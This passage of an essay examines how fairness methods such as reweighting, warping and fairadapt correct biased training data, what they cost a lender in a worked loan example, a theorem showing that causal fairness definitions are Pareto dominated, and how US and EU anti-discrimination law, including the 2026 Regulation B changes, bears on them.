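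The fairer models sometimes did worse than an ordinary one when tested on the biased outcomes, but they did better on the correct outcomes, and their advantage grew with the amount of added bias. However, for the main experiment on the criminal records, Wick and colleagues first discarded some records so that both groups had the same correct re-arrest rate. When they kept the original difference, enforcing fairness reduced accuracy if the added bias was small and improved it only if the bias was large.

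The researchers concede that their argument "appears to beg the question", because they assume that the truth is fair and then find that fairness improves accuracy. They reply that a random classifier is also fair but not accurate, so the improvement was not inevitable. This is a good reply, but the result applies only where the groups are nearly equal, and a lender can't learn from biased records whether they are. The reviewers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, found the experimental validation lacking but accepted the paper for its ideas.

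A theorem in *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) has a similar limit. It applies to data in which the disadvantaged group is under-represented and some of its outcomes are wrong. Under certain conditions, training on these data while requiring equal true-positive rates recovers the classifier that is most accurate on the unbiased data. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) extends the result to any distribution, provided that this classifier is fair and is robust in a certain sense.

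### When enforcing equality overshoots

Wick and colleagues also tested selection bias, in which the recorded outcomes may be right but the sample is unrepresentative. They made people with good outcomes in the protected group less likely to enter the training data. Two of the fair methods, including the Kamiran and Calders weights, then overcompensated and became unfair to the other group. A third method stayed almost perfectly fair because it measured the gap between the groups on a separate, unbiased sample of people without recorded outcomes.

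*How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) explains why. Suppose half of each group has high savings, and in both groups high savers repay at 90% and low savers at 30%. The records include everyone in group A but are missing half of the people in group B who repaid. High savers are more likely to repay and so more likely to be missing, which leaves only 39% of group B's recorded borrowers with high savings. A model that predicts the true rates therefore averages 60% for group A and 53.6% for group B in these records. If a lender forces this 6.4-point gap to zero, it will favour group B by about the same amount among actual applicants.

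If the bias affects only the outcomes, the records still have the right mix of people, so the gap between the groups' average predictions from a model is the same in the records as in the real population. Equalising those averages is then the right aim, provided that the groups' true outcome rates are equal.

According to Favier and colleagues, the Kamiran and Calders weights should work best against selection bias, because they can exactly reverse selection that depends only on group and outcome. The reversal is exact only if the overall outcome rate in the records is the true one, which it isn't in the example above. In their experiments, which used random forests, the weights did worse against selection bias than expected. Favier and colleagues had no theoretical explanation for this, but suspect that random forests respond less to weights than other models do.

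They also show that biased data rarely determine how the fair world should look. In one of their invented data sets, 56% of men and 44% of women have a good outcome. If the true rate is the same for both sexes and only the outcomes are biased, that rate could be anything from 33% to 67%. In another data set, no common rate fits, so data can at least rule out some assumptions. A method that produces a single fair world, such as warping, has to set the rate in some other way, such as by using a reference group.

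Other experiments with added bias give mixed results. In *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, Sharma, Deshpande and Shah (2023) added bias to the training data, but not the test data, of several standard data sets. Many fair classifiers became much less accurate and less fair as the bias grew, while results with the Kamiran and Calders weights stayed relatively stable. A simple logistic regression trained on correct data often beat most of the fair classifiers trained on biased data. In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022), enforcing equalised odds became less effective at recovering the best model for the minority as the difference between the error rates in the two groups' recorded outcomes grew.

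### Exams and biased annotators

Human prejudice may not follow the formula that researchers choose for injecting bias. A few data sets contain both biased judgements by people and a more reliable measure of the same thing. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) uses one that contains students' actual exam results and judgements of those students by annotators whom researchers had primed to be biased against boys.

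The method in *ProbLog4Fairness* requires the modeller to describe in a short program how the bias arose. When trained on the annotators' judgements, it predicted the exam results better than the comparison methods did, and the gap between boys and girls in its predictions was close to the gap in the actual results. The comparison methods appeared better when all the methods were scored on the annotators' judgements instead. The sample is small, since only 67 girls and 82 boys failed the exam.

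*ABCFair* (2024), which compares many fairness methods, found the same reversal in a data set on school performance. Methods with a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy on biased outcomes did worse on the unbiased ones, where making a method fairer also made it more accurate.

These data sets show whether a method can correct biased judgements, but not whether it can construct a FiND world, because the exam results may themselves reflect an effect of sex on schooling. *ProbLog4Fairness* explicitly excludes that question.

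### Benchmarks of pre-processing methods

Bothmann co-wrote both warping studies described so far, so independent comparisons would be useful. Two recent benchmarks compare older pre-processing methods, but neither includes warping or fairadapt.

*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) tested four methods on the American census data, the Broward County records and the German credit data.

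| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Kamiran and Calders weights | Improved fairness on all three data sets |
| Feldman and colleagues' repair | Little or no improvement |
| Calmon and colleagues' optimisation | Improved fairness and kept a realistic share of good outcomes |
| Learned fair representations | Ideal metrics, but often gave everyone the same outcome |

The last of these methods recodes each person's features so that they reveal as little as possible about the group. It often removed every positive outcome from the census data and the criminal records, and it made every outcome in the German data positive. The groups then have equal outcomes, but a model has no differences in outcome to learn from. This unintended result is a more extreme version of the coin tosses.

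*Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested three of these methods, all but Calmon and colleagues', on synthetic data generated with differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to protect the people in the original records. Pre-processing reduced both the differences between groups and predictive performance. Weighting reduced performance the least, while learned representations came closest to removing the differences. Relaxing the privacy protection made the data more useful overall but hardly changed how the methods compared.

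The weights do well in both benchmarks, although they are the simplest of these methods and largely ignore composition. But the benchmarks measure success by group metrics and prediction, so they can't show which method comes closest to a fair world.

### Privilege scores

Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues (2025), in *Privilege Scores*, use the two worlds to measure what group membership does to each person's prediction. A person's privilege score is their predicted probability in the real world minus their predicted probability in the FiND world:

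δ = π(x) − ψ(x_F)

Here x stands for the recorded features and x_F for the features in the FiND world. A negative score means the person's prediction would be higher in the FiND world.

In the loan example, the original model, which uses only savings, predicts 63.6% for low savers and 88.3% for high savers. When fairadapt turns a low saver in group B into a high saver, the new model predicts 90%, so this person's score is −26.4 points. The change in savings accounts for 24.7 of these points, and replacing the model accounts for the other 1.7. Another low saver with an identical record, whom fairadapt happens to leave as a low saver, gets a prediction of 70% and a score of −6.4 points.

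If group membership affects several features, each feature's contribution can depend on the order in which the analyst changes them. Bothmann and colleagues average over all possible orders, which gives Shapley values. To get a confidence interval, they resample the data many times and repeat the whole procedure, including the warping, on each resample.

The scores were tested in 50 simulations with 1,000 people each. With the right graph, the average error was close to zero for both methods, but the mean squared error was 0.011 for fairadapt and 0.012 for warping. An individual's score was therefore typically off by about 10 or 11 points, which is a lot for a measure meant to show who qualifies for affirmative action. With an arrow missing from the graph, the typical error rose to about 13 points for warping and 15 for fairadapt. The 90% confidence intervals were wider than necessary, since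 they contained the true score about 97% of the time with the right graph and 94% or 95% with the wrong one. They allow only for sampling error, so a worse mistake in the graph could put the true score outside them.

Bothmann and colleagues then applied warping to mortgage applications from 2022. In Louisiana, the average score of non-white applicants was −24.9 points. Changes in loan amount, debt and loan purpose accounted for only 6.7 points, and the rest came from the difference between the two models. This remainder could reflect direct discrimination or something missing from the data, such as credit history. After adjustment for the other features, white applicants' scores were about 22 points higher than those of non-white applicants in Louisiana, 10 points higher in Wisconsin and 4 points higher in New York County. These figures don't measure how much of each disparity is due to discrimination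 by lenders.

In data on 22,407 law students, the outcome was whether they passed the bar exam. Black students had an average score of −14.9 points, of which 11.1 came from their results on the LSAT admission test. Bothmann and colleagues conclude that policies for racial equality should aim to equalise LSAT scores. This doesn't follow if the test measures students' preparation without improving it, because coaching them for the LSAT might then raise their scores without helping them pass the bar. The data also include only people who got into law school, so they have the selection problem that Fawkes and colleagues described.

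### What would a convincing test on real data need?

A convincing test would score the method on outcomes it never transformed. With the exam data, researchers could warp only the annotators' judgements, using girls as the reference group, and compare the warped judgements with the boys' actual results. Warping could fail this test, because it would remove any real difference between boys and girls along with the annotators' bias.

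The researchers should also run a method known to be wrong, such as replacing one group's outcomes with coin tosses. If it scores as well as warping, the test is uninformative. They should measure accuracy within the disadvantaged group, since a method can close the gap between groups while assigning the new outcomes to the wrong people. They should choose the causal graph and reference group before seeing the correct outcomes, so that they can't pick the version with the best results.

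An equalised distribution meant to predict the effect of an intervention needs a different test. In the loan example, equalising savings would raise group B's repayment rate to 75% if nothing confounds savings and repayment, but only to 70.5% in the version with steady jobs. A lender could check which figure is right by giving grants to randomly chosen borrowers in group B until 60% of the group had high savings, then recording how many repaid. With 1,000 borrowers, the margin of error would be just under 3 points, small enough to distinguish the two figures in most cases. Strictly, the trial would measure the effect of grants, not of savings in general.

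No such trial could test the 82% repayment rate that group B has in the FiND world, because nobody can assign repayment behaviour.

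## What happens when the resulting model decides about real people?

A lender's applicants have real savings and will actually repay or default, whatever distribution its model was trained on. Nabi and Shpitser criticise an earlier method that repaired the training data but left new cases unchanged, because its guarantee against discrimination held only in the repaired distribution. They compare this to covariate shift, a familiar problem in machine learning in which a model is used on data that differ from its training data.

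### Three ways to handle an applicant

Suppose the lender has removed every effect of group, with group A as the reference, so its model predicts 90% for high savers and 70% for low savers. When someone from group B applies, the lender can

- transform the applicant's savings, as warping and fairadapt do, which gives a low saver in group B a 3/7 chance of counting as a high saver,
- average over the savings the applicant might have had in the equalised world, as Nabi and Shpitser propose,
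- or put the recorded savings into the model.

| | Transformed | Averaged | Left as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| High saver in group B | 90% | 82% | 90% |
| Low saver in group B | 90% or 70% | 82% | 70% |
| Average prediction, group A | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Average prediction, group B | 82% | 82% | 76% |
| Lender needs the applicant's group | yes | no | no |

Only the first two options equalise the average predictions. Averaging does so by ignoring savings, the only feature on record. With more features, the modeller has some choice over which variables to leave out of the repair. Leaving out more preserves more information about each applicant, but may require a fair distribution that is further from the real one.

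Leaving applicants' data unadjusted makes very little difference here. With a cut-off of 75%, the lender approves the high savers and refuses everyone else, just as it would with a model trained on the recorded data.

Nabi and colleagues' later method, which trains on past cases and new applicants together, can avoid averaging, but it assumes that new applicants come from the same population as past ones. A lender that becomes known for approving low savers may attract more of them, and the assumption would then fail.

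### Right in one world and wrong in the other

Suppose the repair turns a low saver in group B into a high saver. The model then predicts a 90% chance that she will repay, which is correct for the FiND world if the causal graph and the estimates are right. In the real world, people with her record repay 60% of the time. The two figures can both be correct because they describe different worlds, but the lender will be repaid at the real-world rate.

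Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply. The lender earns $1,000 when a borrower repays and loses $3,000 when one defaults, so it breaks even at a repayment rate of 75% and uses that rate as its cut-off.

| | Transformed | Averaged | Left as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in A and B | 600, 600 | 1,000, 1,000 | 600, 300 |
| Defaults in B that the model predicts | 60 | 180 | 30 |
| Actual defaults in B | 165 | 325 | 45 |
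| Total profit | $300,000 | −$20,000 | $480,000 |

Transforming applicants costs the lender $180,000 compared with leaving them as they are. The whole difference comes from the 300 low savers it now approves, of whom 180 repay and 120 default.

Warping can greatly change the prediction for an individual. Bothmann and colleagues illustrate this with the Broward County criminal records, using white defendants as the reference group. One non-white man aged 63 had 23 prior offences. Warping reduced these to 15, and his predicted chance of reoffending within two years fell from 83% to 30%. Predictions for non-white defendants fell by 9.2 percentage points on average, but rose for 24% of them.

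White defendants' records stayed the same and their average prediction hardly moved, but some individual predictions changed a great deal. Each prior offence has about a third of its previous weight in the new model, so the prediction for a white woman aged 50 with 30 prior offences fell from 94% to 53%. Bothmann and colleagues stress that this is an illustration, not a tool ready for use.

The harm done by an error is harder to judge here than in the loan example. A bank knows whether it got its money back, but a court's records show who was arrested again, not who committed another crime. If the police arrest non-white people more often for the same behaviour, the 83% is too high, and correcting it harms nobody. If the man really is that likely to reoffend, a judge who relies on the 30% will underestimate the danger to other people. The records alone can't show how much of the difference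 is due to policing.

### Who bears the loss?

In the loan example, the lender loses the $180,000 first. It could recover the money by charging the 975 borrowers who repay about $185 more each, and 435 of those borrowers belong to group B. The 120 new borrowers who default end up with debts and a worse credit history. The 180 new borrowers who repay get a loan that the lender would otherwise have refused them.

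Bothmann and colleagues argue that society can take responsibility for the effects of ethnicity. This is also a reply to the objection about costs, since society may decide to bear them. Under their definition of fairness, a model that predicts the real probability perfectly can still lead to unfair decisions, and a mismatch with real outcomes doesn't show that a decision was unfair.

This reply has some merit, because ordinary lending also harms people. If the lender makes no repair, it refuses all 700 low savers in group B, including 420 who would have repaid. Those 420 people lose out because they belong to a group whose members have had less chance to save.

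But the reply is an argument for making society pay, not a private lender. A government could do this by paying the lender $600 for each of the 300 extra loans, which would cover the loss. Without such a payment, the cost falls on whoever happens to own the bank or borrow from it. In criminal justice, some of the harm would fall on victims, and payments could not spread the harm of an assault evenly across the population.

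A lender can make its decisions with the model trained on warped data and keep a second model, trained on real outcomes, to estimate how many borrowers will default. That way, the defaults are less likely to surprise it. The difference between the two models' predictions also shows what the policy costs, which anyone who has to approve it would want to know.

### Policies that every stakeholder could improve

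Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues make a more general objection in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022). They prove that when a policy satisfies a common causal definition of fairness, there is almost always another available policy that every stakeholder of a certain kind would prefer.

Their example is a college that can admit only a limited share b of its applicants and knows each applicant's race and test score. Stakeholders judge the value of admitting someone with the characteristics x by

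u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × 1(belongs to the target group)

The target group might be one with few members in higher education. The last term is 1 for members of this group and 0 for everyone else, and λ, which can be zero or any positive number, measures how much a stakeholder values diversity. A policy is "strongly Pareto dominated" if another policy within the same limit on places is better by every stakeholder's measure.

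The theorem covers these definitions:

- Counterfactual equalised odds requires the same admission rate in each race among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and likewise among those who would not.
- Conditional principal fairness makes the same comparison among applicants who also share certain features and would fare alike if the college rejected them.
- Path-specific fairness requires that changing an applicant's race along chosen causal paths leaves their chance of admission the same on average. Counterfactual fairness is the version that includes every path.

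The main assumption is that stakeholders agree on how to rank applicants within each group and on which applicants are worth admitting at all. They may disagree only about how to weigh one group against another. The values u(x) must also vary smoothly, without large numbers of applicants with exactly the same value. "Almost always" is used here in a technical sense, meaning that exceptions exist but depend on coincidences that a slight change in the population would remove.

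The reasoning is easiest to follow for counterfactual equalised odds. Stakeholders agree on how to rank applicants within each race, so if a policy doesn't set one cut-off per race and admit everyone above it, there is another policy they would all prefer. With two races, the college has two cut-offs to choose, and both are fixed once it has to fill the available places and give applicants who would graduate the same chance of admission whatever their race. The definition also requires equal chances among applicants who would not graduate, but the college has no cut-off left to adjust, so this condition can hold only by luck.

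Nilforoshan and colleagues then simulated 100,000 applicants. People in the target group had fewer educational opportunities, which lowered their preparation and their test scores. For every fairness definition tested, another policy produced more graduates and admitted more students from the target group than the policy that satisfied the definition. One of these definitions was counterfactual predictive parity, which requires that rejected applicants of each race would have been equally likely to graduate if admitted. The general theorem doesn't cover this less demanding definition, but a separate result shows that it has the same problem in some common cases.

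### From counterfactual fairness to a lottery

In the simulation, counterfactual fairness forced the college to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their score. It requires the applicant with the highest chance of admission to have the same chance as the average of the people this applicant might have been in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if everyone in it has the maximum. If any test score is possible after a change of race, everyone in the other group must therefore have the maximum chance. By the same argument in the other direction, everyone in the first group must have that chance too.

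If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could admit people by age but still not by score. Nilforoshan and colleagues doubt that anyone who proposed the definition intended this.

The loan example shows why a lottery is hard to defend. Suppose the lender can make only 1,200 loans. If it has averaged over savings, all applicants have the same prediction, so it has to choose at random. About 600 people in each group get a loan, and 897 of the 1,200 repay. If the lender transforms applicants instead, each group still gets 600 loans, but 975 people repay. Anyone who values repayment would prefer the second policy, whatever they think about diversity.

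### Replies to the theorem

Nilforoshan and colleagues point out that if changing race shifted every test score by the same amount c, the college could satisfy counterfactual fairness without a lottery by using two cut-offs c apart. A lottery is also unnecessary under any rank-preserving rule, which gives each person exactly one counterpart at the same rank. For example, a college that admits the top 60% of each race would then treat every applicant and their counterpart alike. The general theorem doesn't apply here, because for counterfactual fairness it assumes that people with the same real value could have a range of counterfactual values.

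Warping and fairadapt can therefore avoid the result for continuous features, but only by making an assumption about ranks that no data can confirm. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such exact counterparts to be rare, because race probably affects test scores in complex ways that differ from person to person.

One can also object to how the theorem measures value. The stakeholders all care about who graduates in the real world, whereas Bothmann and colleagues would judge applicants by their probability of success in the FiND world. "Every stakeholder" means everyone who judges a policy by graduates and diversity, which excludes anyone who thinks it wrong in itself for a decision to reflect the effects of race. A critic who rejects this standard still has to explain to the target group why a policy that admits fewer of its members is better for them.

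Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the fairness constraints and choose the policy with the best expected consequences, including any value placed on diversity. They admit that it is hard to estimate the effects of decisions and to find out what people want. Their alternative generally requires a different cut-off for each race, so it raises the same legal problem as transforming applicants' records.

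### American law on treating applicants differently

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which depends on results. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids disparate treatment by race or sex in any part of a credit transaction. Suppose two applicants both have savings of 45, and they differ only in that one belongs to group A. The lender raises the other applicant's figure to 60 and approves only that applicant. The rejected applicant would have a strong claim of disparate treatment, and wanting to correct past injustice is not a general defence.

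Lenders may not have the information they need, because Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids them to ask about race or sex. Exceptions include the data that mortgage lenders must collect for monitoring.

The rule for employers is more explicit. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has forbidden them to adjust employment test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. The repair by Feldman and colleagues, which turned a woman's 750 points and a man's 500 into the same 625, would plainly break this rule if an employer applied it to a hiring test. In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard's and the University of North Carolina's use of race in admissions.

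Changing only the training data is easier to defend. If a lender reweights its records of past borrowers and leaves group out of the model, two applicants with identical records get the same prediction. Some legal risk remains, because a court might object that the lender chose the weights for their effect on racial groups.

The law thus favours leaving applicants' records as they are, even though doing so changes no decisions in the loan example. Bothmann and colleagues cite laws against distinguishing people by race or sex, but an American court could use the same principle against their method.

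### What has changed in the United States since 2025

Under disparate impact law, a lender with a large gap in approvals between groups used to have a reason to look for a model that would narrow it.

In April 2025, an executive order told federal agencies to stop relying on disparate-impact liability as far as possible. That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the lending rules, proposed removing it from Regulation B. The proposal received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed to the change, according to the law firm Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). The Bureau still published a largely unchanged final rule on April 22, 2026, effective July 21.

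According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the final rule makes three main changes. It ends the "effects test", the regulation's name for disparate impact. It narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. It restricts special purpose credit programmes, through which a lender can offer credit to a disadvantaged group.

These programmes would have been the obvious legal basis for transforming applicants' records by race or sex. The consumer law centre NCLC says in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) that the rule practically ends them for for-profit lenders. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) explains that the CFPB justified this partly with the Harvard ruling. Leininger and colleagues compare moving to the FiND world with a kind of affirmative action. The comparison is reasonable,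 but it now makes the method harder to defend in the United States.

Disparate impact still applies under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under many state laws, so lawyers writing for Mondaq advise lenders to keep testing for it. It also remains in Title VII, and only Congress can change that. For other loans, the federal regulator had stopped using the doctrine before the rule took effect. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the regulator now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. It is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

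### European law

European law regulates access to sensitive data separately from discrimination. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin and health. Sex is not one of them, so a lender can record it under the ordinary data protection rules. The lender needs a specific exception to use ethnic origin.

The AI Act contains such an exception for detecting and correcting bias. In its original form, it covered only the providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the organisations that develop them. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The amendment of July 2026 moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems and to deployers, the organisations that use a system. The processing must be strictly necessary for detecting or correcting bias, and the organisation must

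- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough,
- limit any reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes,
- control and document who has access,
- keep the data from other parties,
- delete it once the bias is corrected or the storage period ends, whichever comes first,
- and record why it had to use the data.

Correcting training data fits these conditions fairly well. A lender can use past borrowers' ethnic origin to compute weights or warped records, train the model, and then delete the ethnic data. Transforming applicants' data fits much less well, because the lender needs every new applicant's ethnic origin for as long as it uses the model. It could argue that each transformation corrects a bias and delete the ethnic data after each decision, but the exception isn't meant to cover a routine step in every application.

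Being allowed to process the data does not necessarily allow the lender to treat applicants differently. EU directives forbid direct discrimination by sex or ethnic origin in access to goods and services, including loans. In the 2011 *Test-Achats* case, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a provision that had let insurers use statistics to charge men and women different premiums. A man could make a similar complaint if the lender left his savings figure at 45 but raised a woman's from 45 to 60.

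The directives do allow member states to adopt measures that compensate for disadvantages linked to sex or ethnic origin, so national law may permit a targeted programme. Indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, also remains unlawful unless the lender can justify the practice that causes it. A lender can respond by changing its training data or dropping a feature it can't justify, and neither requires it to know a new applicant's group.
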